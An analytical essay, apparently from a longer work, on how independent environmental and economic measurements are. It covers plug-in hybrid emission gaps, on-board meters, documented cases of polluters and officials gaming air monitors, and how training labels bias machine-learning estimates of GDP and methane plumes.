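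In their ICCT report, Díaz and colleagues extend the comparison to cars registered up to 2023. They kept 7.8 million of 12.5 million records after removing incomplete, implausible and repeated ones. A gap of 100 per cent means the car emits twice its certified value.

| Year of registration | Gap for petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids | Gap for plug-in hybrids | Share of new plug-in hybrids in the data |
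|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% | 54% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% | 38% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% | 16% |

The plug-in hybrids of 2023 emitted about five times their certified CO₂. The sample is not random, because a car enters it mainly when it visits a garage, and the owner has to consent. Newer cars have had fewer visits, and those that report wirelessly tend to be expensive models. The ICCT corrected for this by weighting each model by its sales. For petrol and diesel cars from 2023, the correction lowers the gap between real-world and certified emissions from almost 23 per cent to 19, so the choice of method could account for the apparent rise since 2021, but the gap for plug-in hybrids is far too large to be explained this way.

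Drivers' own records provide a partial check. On the German website Spritmonitor.de, drivers log the distance they cover and the fuel they buy. About 300,000 of these cars passed the ICCT's filters, and the petrol and diesel cars registered from 2021 to 2023 show a gap of 11 to 12 per cent, smaller than the gap the meters show. The ICCT attributes part of the difference to the small number of company cars on the site.

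### How a plug-in hybrid gets its certified figure

A plug-in hybrid has no single level of emissions. It can emit nothing on a short trip with a full battery and as much as a petrol car once the battery is empty. The laboratory measures both conditions, and the rules combine them:

certified CO₂ = U · B + (1 − U) · M,

where B is the CO₂ per kilometre while the car is using up its battery, M the CO₂ per kilometre when the engine does the work, and U the utility factor, the share of driving that the rules assume takes place on the battery. The utility factor comes from a curve in the legislation and depends only on the car's electric range. Nobody measures it for the car in question.

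A car with a battery range of 70 kilometres might emit 0 grams per kilometre on electricity and 150 grams on its engine. The original European curve assumes that such a car does about 84 per cent of its driving on electricity, so its certified value is 0.16 × 150 = 24 grams per kilometre. The European Commission has accepted that the assumed electric share is too high. It adjusted the curve for new types of car from 2025 and plans a second correction for 2027.

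| Share of electric driving | Source of the share | CO₂, grams per km |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | Original curve | 24 |
| 54% | Curve from 2025 | 69 |
| 34% | Curve planned for 2027 | 99 |
| 30% | An owner who seldom plugs in | 105 |

If 30 per cent of real driving is electric, the car emits more than four times its certified value, although the laboratory measured both conditions correctly. Two smaller effects widen the gap. Suppose the engine emits 180 grams on real roads, 20 per cent more than in the laboratory, and often starts during "electric" driving to help with acceleration, so that this driving emits an average of 50 grams. The total becomes 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 180 = 141 grams, almost six times the certified figure. The lower share of electric driving still accounts for 81 of the 117 grams in the gap.

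The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) of meter data from 220,000 plug-in hybrids registered in 2024. The cars emitted an average of 145 grams of CO2 per kilometre, against a certified 24. Öko-Institut's *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of plug-in hybrid vehicles*, about a study of roughly a million such cars from 2021 to 2023, attributes the gap mainly to the low share of electric driving. It puts their real consumption at 5.9 litres per 100 kilometres, close to the 7 or so of ordinary combustion cars. These studies and the ICCT's all rely on the same on-board meters, so their agreement mostly confirms the calculations.

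The formula also explains why the gap has grown. A larger battery raises the assumed electric share, U, and an increase in U from 84 to 90 per cent lowers the certified value in the example from 24 to 15 grams. Real emissions fall only if the owner drives more on electricity, and the battery's extra weight tends to raise them.

### What the manufacturers say

Carmakers have a strong answer to any charge of cheating, because they applied a curve that lawmakers wrote and cannot make their customers plug in. In the example, identical cars emit 76 grams if the owner drives 80 per cent on electricity and 167 grams if the owner manages only 10 per cent, so no certified value could be right for both.

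They also argue that drivers now cover more of their distance on electricity, so a harsher curve would be unfair to newer models. They want the European Union to cancel the 2027 correction, according to The Next Web. newmobility.news reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. It also quotes Peter Mock, who heads the ICCT in Europe, rejecting the claim about electric driving. The 2024 data support his view. Average certified emissions of plug-in hybrids fell from 28 to 24 grams between the 2023 and 2024 registrations, while average real emissions rose from 138 to 145, although individual models may have improved.

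A company that sells 80 petrol cars certified at 120 grams of CO2 per kilometre and 20 plug-in hybrids certified at 24 has an average of about 101 grams. If regulators counted the plug-in hybrids at 145, the average would be 125. Under the European rules, a maker that misses its target pays 95 euros for each gram of excess on every car it registers. Makers are not to blame for how people drive these cars, but the penalty explains why they prefer the old curve. Ariadne (2025), a German research project, suggests that regulators could use on-board data instead of the test cycle for plug-in hybrids.

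The ICCT estimates, according to newmobility.news, that new plug-in hybrids add 20 million tonnes of uncounted CO₂ a year. The estimate is based on 840,000 new cars each emitting 99 grams per kilometre more than certified over 240,000 kilometres. It therefore covers the lifetime excess emissions of one year's new cars, which are not all released in that year.

### How independent the on-board meter is

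The meter's great advantage over tests is that it records all of the car's driving, so a car cannot be set up to perform better only while it is being measured. In other respects, it is among the least independent instruments in this field, because the carmaker makes it, installs it and collects most of its readings. According to Díaz and colleagues, no data that member states collected themselves have appeared yet.

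| | Outsiders' road test, as in the 2014 study | Official real-driving test | Roadside sensor | On-board fuel meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent control | Yes | Partly, since the maker arranges the approval trip | Yes | No |
| Unpredictable observation | Yes, if the maker does not expect it | Partly, since the conditions are public | Mostly | Hardly needed, since it records all driving |
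| Unlinked errors | Yes | Yes | Mostly, unless it uses certified CO₂ | Mostly |
| Independent calibration | Yes, on known gases | Yes, on known gases | Yes for the gas ratio | No, but authorities check it |
| Independent interest | Depends on the sponsor | Weak for approval tests | Depends on the sponsor | No |

Authorities require makers to show that the meter is accurate to within 5 per cent, both during type approval and in later checks on production. But type approval is a laboratory test, which a car can recognise, so a meter could in principle be accurate in the test and read low on the road. There is no evidence that any maker has done this, and an outsider could expose it by comparing the meter's reading with the fuel put into the tank.

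An unintentional meter error within the tolerance would change the gap for petrol and diesel cars much more than the gap for plug-in hybrids. If every meter read 5 per cent too high, the true gap for petrol and diesel cars would be about 13 per cent instead of 19, close to what drivers record on Spritmonitor.de. If every meter read 5 per cent too low, it would be about 25 per cent. The fivefold figure for plug-in hybrids would stay between about 4.8 and 5.3.

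A carmaker that wanted to mislead regulators about its plug-in hybrids would adjust its meters to read low, which would hide part of the gap. The makers' own meters still show a fivefold excess, so the true excess is unlikely to be much smaller. This reasoning may not hold for long, because European law requires the Commission to assess whether it can use the meter data to adjust each maker's CO₂ performance from 2030. If high readings start to cost makers money, they will have a stronger reason to understate them, and the data from 2021 to 2023 will no longer be a safe guide to their honesty. The analysts also have interests in the result. The European Climate Foundation funded the ICCT report, and T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* calls on the European Union to resist the carmakers.

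### Euro 7 and the on-board monitor

The meters record fuel use, which is enough to calculate CO₂ emissions but not NOx. The European Union's new emission standard, Euro 7, adds an on-board monitoring system for pollutants. The standard has applied to new types of car since 29 November 2026 and will apply to all new cars a year later, as Libnanews' *Euro 7* explains. Few cars on the road will have the monitor at first, because models that already have approval can stay on sale until the later date.

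After every trip, the car must calculate its NOx emissions per kilometre. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1707* (2025), it may use a sensor, a model or both. A modelled value is the maker's estimate of what its own car emits, so it adds little as a check on the maker. The rules reduce this problem by requiring the car to record what share of each trip's distance relied on modelled data, so analysts can exclude trips that used it.

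The car sends the data wirelessly to servers that the maker controls, and the maker passes them to the authorities once a year without identifying individual cars. The first delivery is due before the end of 2027. The regulation left the method of delivery to be decided later. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) listed the shared data infrastructure among the matters on which the Commission was proposing to amend the law.

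The regulation limits the maker's ability to choose favourable trips. A standard mathematical function turns each trip's data into a string of characters, which determines which trips the car sends. The selection is effectively random, and nobody at the maker chooses the trips. But the maker writes the software that produces the readings. Seals and authenticated data could protect a reading on its way to the authorities, but they could not correct one that was false from the start.

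The monitor was also designed to catch tampering by owners. Origo's *Komoly felügyeletet kapnak az új autók, véget érhet az emissziós trükközés* (2026), a Hungarian report on the new standard, stresses its use against owners who remove particle filters or block exhaust recirculation. The maker is reasonably independent in these cases because it has no interest in hiding owners' tampering, except where that might be mistaken for a fault of its own.

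Manufacturers could benefit from a rule that excludes a car from the authorities' road tests of exhaust emissions when its monitor shows an "error" status. The monitor shows this status when it detects a fault or tampering that justifies a repair, and the regulation suggests triggering it when emissions reach about 2.5 times the limit. The exclusion is sensible for one broken car, which should be in a workshop, but if a design flaw caused errors in thousands of cars, the tests would include only the unaffected ones. The flaw would still show up in the status data, and drivers would complain because the system warns them and eventually restricts the car's use.

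Anyone with a standard scan tool can read a car's stored monitoring data through its diagnostic port, along with the NOx signal, which the car must update at least once a second. A test team can drive with its own portable instrument and check the maker's sensor against it second by second, although the car could detect the connection to the port.

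## How the parties being measured adapt

Carmakers' fuel meters have been fairly reliable partly because a high reading has not yet cost anyone money. An outsider's instrument can also become less reliable once its results have consequences. People who know they are being measured may change what they do, and some of those changes improve the reading without improving actual performance.

Suppose a factory emits 10 units of soot a day and wants the regulator's monitor to record 4. The regulator runs the monitor one day in six, on dates it publishes. The factory has four ways to bring the monitor's average reading to 4.

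| What the factory does | Monitor's average | True daily average |
|---|---|---|
| Runs cleanly on monitored days only | 4 | 9 |
| Sends 6 units up a second chimney that has no monitor | 4 | 10 |
| Partly blocks the monitor's inlet | 4 | 10 |
| Fits a filter | 4 | 4 |

The regulator needs some other source of information to find out which row describes the factory.

### Behaving well on watched days

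The true average of 9 comes from one clean day and five dirty ones, (4 + 5 × 10) / 6. If the regulator watches a share p of all days, and the factory emits w on those days and u on the others, then

true average = p · w + (1 − p) · u,

while the monitor records w. The error is (1 − p) · (u − w), which here is 5/6 × 6, or 5 units. Like any bias that all the readings share, it would not shrink with more years of monitoring.

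A known schedule also makes a good reading cheaper for the factory. Suppose that running cleanly costs $1,000 a day and each high reading brings a $3,000 penalty. If the factory knows the dates, it spends $1,000 on each measured day to save $3,000. If it doesn't know them, and the regulator measures one day in six, a clean day still costs $1,000 but saves only $500 on average. The factory then never runs cleanly, and the monitor correctly records 10. Hiding the schedule therefore makes the reading accurate but the air slightly worse than before. The penalty would have to exceed $6,000 to make the factory run cleanly.

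Many American sites that monitor particulate matter (soot, dust and other fine particles in the air) have run only every sixth day, on a calendar the EPA published in advance each year. Staff had to collect and analyse the filters by hand, which cost about $41,000 a year for a site that ran daily and $21,000 for one that ran every sixth day, and the EPA let many sites choose the cheaper option. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to examine the other five days. The satellite passes at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much haze dims the sunlight over squares of 10 by 10 kilometres, whether or not the monitor below is running.

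Between 2001 and 2013, haze around 1,193 sites that monitored the air one day in six was steady across the five unmonitored days and an average of 1.6 per cent lower on the monitored day. Weather and working weeks do not follow a six-day cycle, so few other explanations fit. Zou found no gap around sites that monitored every day, or around more than 800 sites that measured hazardous pollutants mostly on the same six-day schedule but had no legal limit to meet. When 490 of the one-in-six sites closed, the gap around them disappeared.

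The 1.6 per cent difference is much smaller than the factory's 60 per cent, but each square of haze also includes pollution from traffic, homes and plants that did not respond to the schedule, so it is a poor guide to what any one polluter did. The difference also varied over time. It was more than 7 per cent when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual legal standard of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and about zero when pollution was far below it. If a county's true average were 15.5 micrograms and its unmonitored days were always 7 per cent dirtier than its monitored ones, its monitor would record about 14.6 and the county would appear to meet the standard.

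Local governments probably had a part in this. The EPA penalises counties, not individual factories, for breaching the standard, and local agencies see last month's readings, which factories usually do not. Zou found that agencies were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning about bad air, asking people to drive less and use less energy, on a monitored day. Issuing a warning on a smoggy day falsifies nothing and may really make the air cleaner, but issuing more of them on monitored days biases the readings. This timing accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, however, so warnings cannot explain much of the gap in haze.

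At sites that monitored every third day rather than every sixth, the gap in pollution between unmonitored and monitored days was less than 0.3 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cutting pollution on twice as many days costs more, so it may not have been worth doing. Zou still found a response at the every-third-day sites that were far from any daily monitor.

### Moving out of sight

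Some ships illegally discharge oil at sea. Coast Guard aircraft search for the slicks with radar, which works in the dark, but at night an observer on board cannot confirm by eye what the radar has found, so the evidence is open to challenge in court. In *Temporal displacement of environmental crime*, Vollaard used records of surveillance flights over the Dutch part of the North Sea from 1992 to 2011 to see whether ships took advantage of this by discharging at night.

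A larger number of slicks at night would not prove evasion, since crews might clean their tanks in the evening anyway. Vollaard therefore used the changing time of sunset. In the Netherlands the sun sets before five in December and around ten in June, while routines on board follow the clock. In the version published in 2017, Vollaard reports that illegal discharges increased suddenly after sunset throughout the year, and concludes that even a tiny chance of being caught and a mild punishment can have a major effect on behaviour.

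The radar detected the night-time slicks, but darkness made those detections harder to use as proof against a particular ship. A measurement can therefore remain accurate and still lose much of its value as evidence.

Oil producers burn off unwanted gas in flares. The World Bank's *Methodology for determining the gas flare volumes from satellite data* describes how its researchers use satellites to detect the flares' infrared light, then convert the signal into gas volumes using country-level data. Satellites can miss a flare that burns inside a tall metal casing. If operators enclose 20 of a region's 100 equal flares and the satellites can no longer detect them, the estimated total falls by 20 per cent even if the companies burn as much gas as before.

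Journalismfund.eu's *Oil and gas conceals emissions* summarises an investigation by the journalist Tom Brown and the data scientist Christina Last. They tracked dozens of flares that had disappeared from the satellite database and found companies in Britain, Norway, Germany and the United States replacing open flares with enclosed ones. They used gas-imaging cameras to film enclosed flares that were still polluting. Meanwhile, the World Bank's tracker recorded a worldwide fall in flaring, which campaigners welcomed.

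The investigation is good evidence that some of the recorded decline was not real, but weaker evidence that companies meant to hide their flaring. A company might enclose a flare to spare its neighbours the light and noise, and the flare would still disappear from the satellite record. Dozens of flares are also too few to explain a global trend. The World Bank's *Updating the Global Gas Flaring Tracker Methodology* (January 2026) announced better estimates of where flares are and how much they burn, but did not mention enclosed flares.

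### Altering the air, the instrument or the data

Tampering can produce much larger errors than good timing. *MEP investigates into environmental monitoring data fraud* (2015), a notice on the website of Shanghai's environment bureau, describes a company whose own monitor showed 100 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre when inspectors measured 1,915 at the outlet. In a room next to the monitor, the inspectors found water barrels and nitrogen cylinders that absorbed and diluted the gas before the monitor analysed it. The notice's figures imply a legal limit of about 200, so the company was emitting nearly ten times the limit while its monitor showed half the limit.

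The history of China's city air monitors shows how tampering can move from one part of a measurement to another. Until the central government began automating the network, city environmental bureaus collected and submitted their own readings without outside validation, although the central government judged local officials partly on the results. The bureaus needed only 12 hours of readings to report a daily figure. If the air contained 150 micrograms of particles per cubic meter for half the day and 50 for the other half, a bureau could leave out the dirty hours and report 50, when the true average was 100.

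Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied 654 stations in 123 cities as they joined the automated system. The stations measured PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, with the same instruments and method as before, but the readings now went to the central government in real time. The researchers compared each station's figures just before and just after the change. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms, but satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, so the increase came from a change in reporting rather than in the air.

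The paper describes the jump as 35 per cent of the average after automation, which was about 100 micrograms. The jump was more than 50 per cent of the roughly 65 micrograms the cities had been reporting. Estimates for each of 74 cities found statistically significant under-reporting in 33, and in 12 of those it exceeded 75 micrograms. Under-reporting tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

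Automation made it much harder to alter readings after the instrument had taken them, but officials could still tamper with the air entering it. In early 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air samplers to filter out particles. The station sent live hourly data, which the environment ministry used to rank 74 cities. According to a case summary from InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, auditors noticed unusually low figures from the station on 5 March 2016 and uncovered the fraud. In June 2017, a court sentenced seven people to prison, including two former heads of district environmental protection offices, as reported in Caixin Global's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017). The sentences ran from 15 to 22 months.

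China Daily reports that people in Linfen tampered with air quality monitors more than 100 times in a year, starting in April 2017, and that inspectors found evidence of it at six stations. The national monitoring centre had noticed abnormal data. The prison sentences announced in Xi'an two months after the tampering began did not stop it.

Spraying water near an air quality monitor can lower its reading without anybody touching the device. *What Bad Air?* (Caixin Global, 2018) reports that two water truck drivers in Shaoyang, Hunan province, concentrated their spraying near two monitoring stations during a bout of smog. The city had bought the trucks to suppress dust, particularly at construction sites. *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (Li, 2018) reports similar cases in Jiangxi and Henan, and the ministry's admission that the country lacked effective punishments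 for interfering with stations. Water does remove some particles, so the monitor may correctly measure the air beside it, but that air no longer represents what people elsewhere in the city are breathing.

### Buying influence over the people who measure

In 2016 the central government took the running of nearly 1,500 stations away from the cities and gave it to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself. This should have put the measurements under the control of firms with less reason to please the cities, but the cities could still offer those firms other work.

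Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, examined environmental contracts that cities awarded to these six firms. In 2015, a given city and firm in their sample had a 12.5 per cent chance of signing a contract in any quarter. After the reform, the chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the firm that ran the city's own monitors than for the other five. This effect appeared only in cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

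After a city signed such a contract, the pollution its stations reported fell, but satellite estimates did not. By a rough calculation, the contracts undid between 65 and 130 per cent of the improvement the reform had brought in those cities.

None of this shows a firm changing a particular reading. The satellite estimates follow the ground readings only loosely, so a modest real improvement could go undetected. A city might have cleaned up the streets around its stations without affecting the wider area that the satellite measures. But after the contracts, cities took less action against polluting firms within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with firms further away. A city trying to clean the air near its monitors would probably do the opposite. Collusion is therefore the most plausible explanation, although the paper is recent and other researchers may yet find problems with it.

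### Improving in fact

Measurement can also lead people to pollute less. In Gujarat, plants cut their pollution after auditors had reason to report it accurately. Vollaard notes in an earlier version of the paper (2015) that total illegal discharge in the North Sea had already fallen considerably, so the shift to the hours after sunset was small in absolute terms. If a fleet used to discharge 100 tonnes of oil, half of it at night, and now discharges 10 tonnes, 8 of them at night, the night-time share has risen from 50 to 80 per cent but the sea receives a tenth as much oil. Studying only the share would make the policy look like a failure.

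China's figures reflect changes in both pollution and reporting. Satellite haze declined between 2011 and 2016, while reported PM10 rose in 2012 and 2013 as cities joined the automated system. For a time, more honest reporting made the air look worse while it was improving. In late 2015, when the government announced that private firms would take over the stations, satellite estimates of fine-particle pollution fell sharply, and ground readings fell about two months later. Fisman and colleagues suggest that cities had both reduced pollution and stopped manipulating the data for a while. Afterwards the satellite estimates stayed level while the ground readings kept falling. The contracts with private firms may explain this later decline.

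Observation alone does not guarantee improvement. *Flaring Accountability*, a report by the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, states that gas flaring has not improved significantly despite direct satellite observation and prominent international promises. A satellite can detect flaring, but detection does not itself make it more expensive for a company to continue.

### The costs and traces of adaptation

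A defender of outside measurement could reply that adaptation costs money and leaves traces that other instruments can detect. A good deal of evidence supports both points. Zou found that counties with large gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days often had many jobs in wood products, an industry that uses only about 60 per cent of its capacity and so can shift work between days. Coal plants, by contrast, often run around the clock, and lowering their output every sixth day would be expensive. Counties with clean air had no need to respond, and did not. In almost every case in this section, researchers or inspectors noticed the problem by comparing one source with another, such as a satellite with a ground monitor, or by comparing a month's figures with what they expected.

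Adaptation can be very easy, however. Cotton gauze costs almost nothing, and a ship can wait a few hours for dark. The number of undiscovered cases is also unknown, since only those that left a noticeable trace are on record. Careful cheats can reduce the trace. According to Fisman and colleagues, officials in Xi'an sometimes took the gauze out when the readings became too low and put it back when pollution rose. Officials who tamper with one station risk a mismatch with its neighbours, but they can avoid this by tampering with all the stations in a city.

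Evidence of adaptation is often too weak to identify who is responsible. Zou needed 13 years of satellite data from more than a thousand sites to measure a 1.6 per cent gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days, which is enough to show that the monitoring schedule is a problem but not to fine a particular sawmill. An independent instrument can also lose its value if it becomes the official one. Satellites could check the American monitors partly because no county faced a penalty for haze measured by satellite. If the EPA enforced its standards with a satellite that passed at 10:30, factories would have a reason to run cleanly in the morning and pollute in the afternoon. Enclosed flares, which are harder to see from space, may be an early example, because the World Bank uses satellite data to judge whether countries are burning less gas.

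Night lights may be harder to manipulate, but the case for trusting them is less well tested. Money and Banking's argument from North Korea concerns only one government, which already publishes very little. The cost of manipulation is a better argument. With an elasticity of 0.3, a government that wanted its lights to suggest one extra percentage point of growth would need about 3.3 per cent more light every year. After ten years its lights would have to be almost 40 per cent brighter than its real economy justified, which would take a great many lamps and a lot of electricity. Even so, a government that knew economists were tracking its lights might be more inclined to light rural roads.

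A second instrument is a useful check only if its figures do not depend on the first. Fisman and colleagues chose not to rely on a more detailed set of pollution maps because the maps used machine learning to combine satellite images with readings from the ground monitors. If someone had lowered those readings by putting gauze in the samplers, the maps could have shown clean air over a city where the satellite images showed haze.

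## Learned models that turn sensor signals into estimates

Many newer estimates of methane and GDP come from learned models, as do the pollution maps that Fisman and colleagues avoided. These models can pick a faint signal out of a noisy image better than older methods, but their independence from self-reported figures depends heavily on where their training examples came from.

### How a learned model replaces a formula

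The physical formula for methane rests on laboratory measurements of how the gas absorbs light, so analysts can apply it without any figures from a gas company. A simple regression of GDP on night light needs economic figures, but only to fit a few coefficients. A single coefficient may be too crude, however. *What Can We Learn from Nighttime Lights for Small Geographies?* (2022) uses regional data from six countries and finds that in the United States and Germany light responds less to growth in richer or more densely populated regions, and less to growth in farming. If light grows by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent of growth in a small town, but by only 0.5 per cent in a dense city, then a 2 per cent rise in light means 2 per cent growth in the town and 4 per cent in the city. A single coefficient would be wrong for at least one of them.

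A learned model can find both rules by itself if its examples include towns and cities. Each training example pairs an input, such as an image, with a label, which is the answer attached to it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of them, until its predictions are as close as possible to the labels. A common way is to minimise

Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label and f(xᵢ) the model's prediction. If two examples have identical inputs but labels of 2 and 4, the prediction that minimises this sum is their average, 3. More generally, the model's best prediction for any input is the average label of the examples that resemble it. Nothing in the procedure tests whether the labels are true.

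### Labels from official figures

Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate growth by 35 per cent, which would turn true growth of 2 per cent into a reported 2.7. If an analyst trains a model on satellite images labelled with official growth figures, and all those figures are overstated by 35 per cent, the model will learn to predict 2.7 per cent from images of an economy growing by 2 per cent. Its prediction will match the government's report, so comparing the two will not reveal the overstatement.

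If only half of the training figures were overstated, and the images don't show which half, the model predicts the average of 2 and 2.7, or 2.35, which halves the gap. In general, if a share s of the figures are overstated by 35 per cent, the prediction is 2 × (1 + 0.35 · s). The table adds an honest government whose economy also grows by 2 per cent.

| Training figures | Prediction | Gap for the government that reports 2.7 | Gap for the government that reports 2.0 |
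|---|---|---|---|
| All accurate | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Half overstated, inputs do not reveal which | 2.35 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| Half overstated, inputs reveal which | 2.7 or 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| All overstated | 2.7 | 0 | −0.7 |

In the second and fourth rows, the honest government appears to understate its growth. The third row is the most misleading, because the model's estimate is accurate for the honest government but reproduces the other government's exaggeration.

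The usual test of a learned model would not reveal that it had learned to reproduce exaggerated official figures. Developers keep some examples out of the training data and measure how well the model predicts their labels. If those labels are also official figures, and one is 2.7 when the true value is 2.0, a model that predicts 2.7 has no error on that example, while a model that predicts 2.0 has an error of 0.7 points. Choosing the model with the lowest test error therefore means choosing the one that best reproduces the exaggeration.

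Musthyala, Kargupta and colleagues (2022), in *ReGNL*, trained a neural network to predict a region's GDP from its night light, latitude and longitude. The labels were official quarterly GDP figures for the 50 American states from 2014 to 2018. In the second quarter of 2020, during the pandemic, the network's weighted error was 0.72, against 1.95 for a standard method that extrapolates from past GDP. The paper suggests that similar models could also be used to check the GDP figures of governments known to inflate them, and cites Martinez's early estimates.

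For that purpose, the coordinates are a weakness. Each state has a single latitude and longitude, so the network can use them to identify the state. This helps it predict official GDP, because it can adjust for whatever makes light a poor guide to output in that state. But if some governments in the training data exaggerated, the network could also learn which ones, as in the third row of the table. Training only on American states would avoid this, but the network would then have to apply American relations between light and output to a country at coordinates far from any of its examples, and there would be little reason to trust the result.

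### The pull towards the average

Even with accurate labels, a learned model tends to estimate extreme cases as closer to the average than they are, because noise in the signal makes it hard to tell an unusual economy from an ordinary one with a misleading image. If growth averages 4 per cent across countries and half of the variation in the satellite signal is noise, the model's predictions will lie, on average, halfway between a country's true growth and 4 per cent.

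If a government reports 4 per cent growth in a year when the economy didn't grow, the model will predict about 2 per cent, and only half of the exaggeration will show. If the economy grew by 10 per cent and the government reports this honestly, the model will predict about 7 per cent, and the government will seem to have exaggerated by 3 points. Because its predictions are pulled toward the average, the model is most misleading about slumps and booms, which are the cases an investigator would most want to check. Analysts who know how noisy the signal is can correct for this by stretching the predictions away from the average, but that also magnifies the noise.

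### Labels from another satellite

A model can help measure an economy without being trained on economic figures. In *Illuminating the Global South*, Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) wanted a single series of night lights from 1992 to 2023, but the older DMSP satellites and the newer VIIRS instrument record light differently. Using images from 2013, the one full year that both covered, they trained a model to predict each DMSP reading from the VIIRS readings for the same place and its surroundings. The model combines many decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no splits on the inputs. They then used it to convert later VIIRS images to the DMSP scale.

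The model's training labels are readings from an older satellite, DMSP, so no government could have influenced them by misreporting its GDP, but they do carry that satellite's faults. Chiovelli and colleagues first corrected the DMSP data for light that spills into neighbouring cells and for city centres that had reached the top of the scale, but the converted series still loses much of the newer instrument's precision. They checked the result against household surveys from 34 African countries, censuses in Mozambique, and village surveys in Indonesia and India. The adjusted series followed local living standards more closely than the unadjusted one, especially over time and in small areas, although the researchers describe the correlation as far from perfect.

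The series measures light, so converting it into a growth rate still requires calibration. Chiovelli and colleagues also mention researchers, including Rossi-Hansberg and Zhang (2025), who combine night lights with daytime images and other data to estimate local economic activity. Daytime images show roads, roofs and fields, which can reveal differences between places that are equally dark at night. But the images are typically proprietary, and even where they are free, Chiovelli and colleagues consider the methods too demanding for most economic research projects to replicate. Few outsiders could therefore check how much such an estimate depends on its labels.

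### Finding methane plumes automatically

The standard physical method for finding methane in a detailed satellite image is the matched filter, which scores each pixel by how closely its spectrum resembles methane's absorption pattern. Roads, solar panels and desert dunes can produce a similar pattern, so analysts must check each candidate. A learned detector also uses the surrounding pixels, which helps it distinguish a plume trailing downwind from a patch of ground with a similar spectrum.

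The Dutch space research institute SRON uses machine learning to find methane plumes in images from TROPOMI, a European instrument with pixels several kilometres wide. According to SRON's *Methane super-emitters revealed weekly using satellites and machine learning*, it found 2,974 plumes in 2021, 45 per cent from oil and gas facilities, 35 per cent from urban areas and 20 per cent from coal mines. *Automated detection and monitoring of methane super-emitters using satellite data* (Schuit et al., 2023) reports that follow-up of some detections with higher-resolution satellites found up to ten fossil fuel facilities behind a single detection. A plume in a TROPOMI image is therefore seldom enough to accuse a particular company.

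The United Nations Environment Programme's International Methane Emissions Observatory (IMEO) runs detectors on finer images and notifies governments and companies of leaks. One detector, MARS-S2L, uses Sentinel-2 and Landsat, public satellites that together cover the globe every two days but record only a few broad bands of wavelengths. *Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven analysts labelled 87,929 images of 1,315 sites by outlining any plumes. Only 5,534 images contained one. The team added simulated plumes to clear images so that about half the training images contained a plume. For each one, the software copied the gas from a real plume that analysts had outlined, rotated it to match the wind, and calculated how much light it would absorb.

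The team tested the detector on 43,529 images from 2024, which contained 1,813 plumes confirmed by analysts. It found 79 per cent of the plumes and wrongly flagged 8 per cent of the images without one. A fixed threshold on the physical measurement found the same share of plumes but wrongly flagged 69 per cent of the images without one. These rates imply roughly 3,300 false alarms for the detector and 29,000 for the threshold.

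| Method | Plumes found | Clear images wrongly flagged | Share of flagged images with a plume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical threshold | 1,430 | 28,800 | 5% |
| MARS-S2L, standard setting | 1,430 | 3,300 | 30% |
| MARS-S2L, strict setting | 1,050 | 420 | 72% |

Even at the standard setting, about seven in ten flagged images contain no plume, because images without plumes are much more common. IMEO's analysts therefore check every detection before the observatory notifies anyone. At 697 sites that were not in the training data, the detector found 78 per cent of the plumes, performing almost as well as at sites it was trained on.

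The 79 per cent figure covers only plumes that analysts could find in the images. Leaks too faint for them to see have no label, so the detector's score does not fall when it misses one. Controlled releases avoid this problem. In releases by Stanford researchers, at places absent from the training data, the detector found every one above 3 tonnes an hour, but only 5 of 13 between 0.75 and 2 tonnes an hour. It raised no false alarms, though only a handful of scenes had no release.

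IMEO's second detector uses data from EMIT, an instrument on the International Space Station that records hundreds of narrow wavelength bands, and from two similar satellites. Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2025), in *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources*, tested it on 200 complete EMIT scenes containing 311 plumes that analysts had outlined. The version they chose for daily use found 207 of the plumes and raised 1,501 false alarms. A threshold on a matched filter found 225 plumes but raised 79,273 false alarms, almost 400 per scene. The learned model flagged few enough candidates for a small team to check.

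The team found the false alarms only when it moved from small image tiles to whole scenes. About half of the tiles contained a plume, and the training data came mostly from places with oil and gas equipment. A whole scene is mostly cities, rivers and mountains, which are rare in the training data. An error rate measured on a selected set of examples can therefore be far lower than the rate in daily use.

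### Training on simulated plumes

Researchers can avoid relying on analysts' outlines by training models on simulated plumes. Batchu, Conserva and colleagues (2026), in *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning*, trained a detector called MAPL-EMIT on 3.6 million of them. They simulated puffs of gas drifting in a turbulent wind, used the physics of absorption to calculate how much the gas would dim the light at each wavelength, and applied the dimming to real EMIT scenes. Because they had created the plumes, they knew the exact amount of gas in each pixel, each plume's outline and the location of its source, a level of detail that human analysts could not supply.

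The labels are independent of company reports but depend on the simulation. The team left out light scattering. For simplicity, it also left out variations in water vapour and aerosols, which it found made little difference. It had too few labelled real plumes to test directly whether the simulated ones were realistic, so it relied on the indirect argument that a model trained on unrealistic plumes would not have worked on real images.

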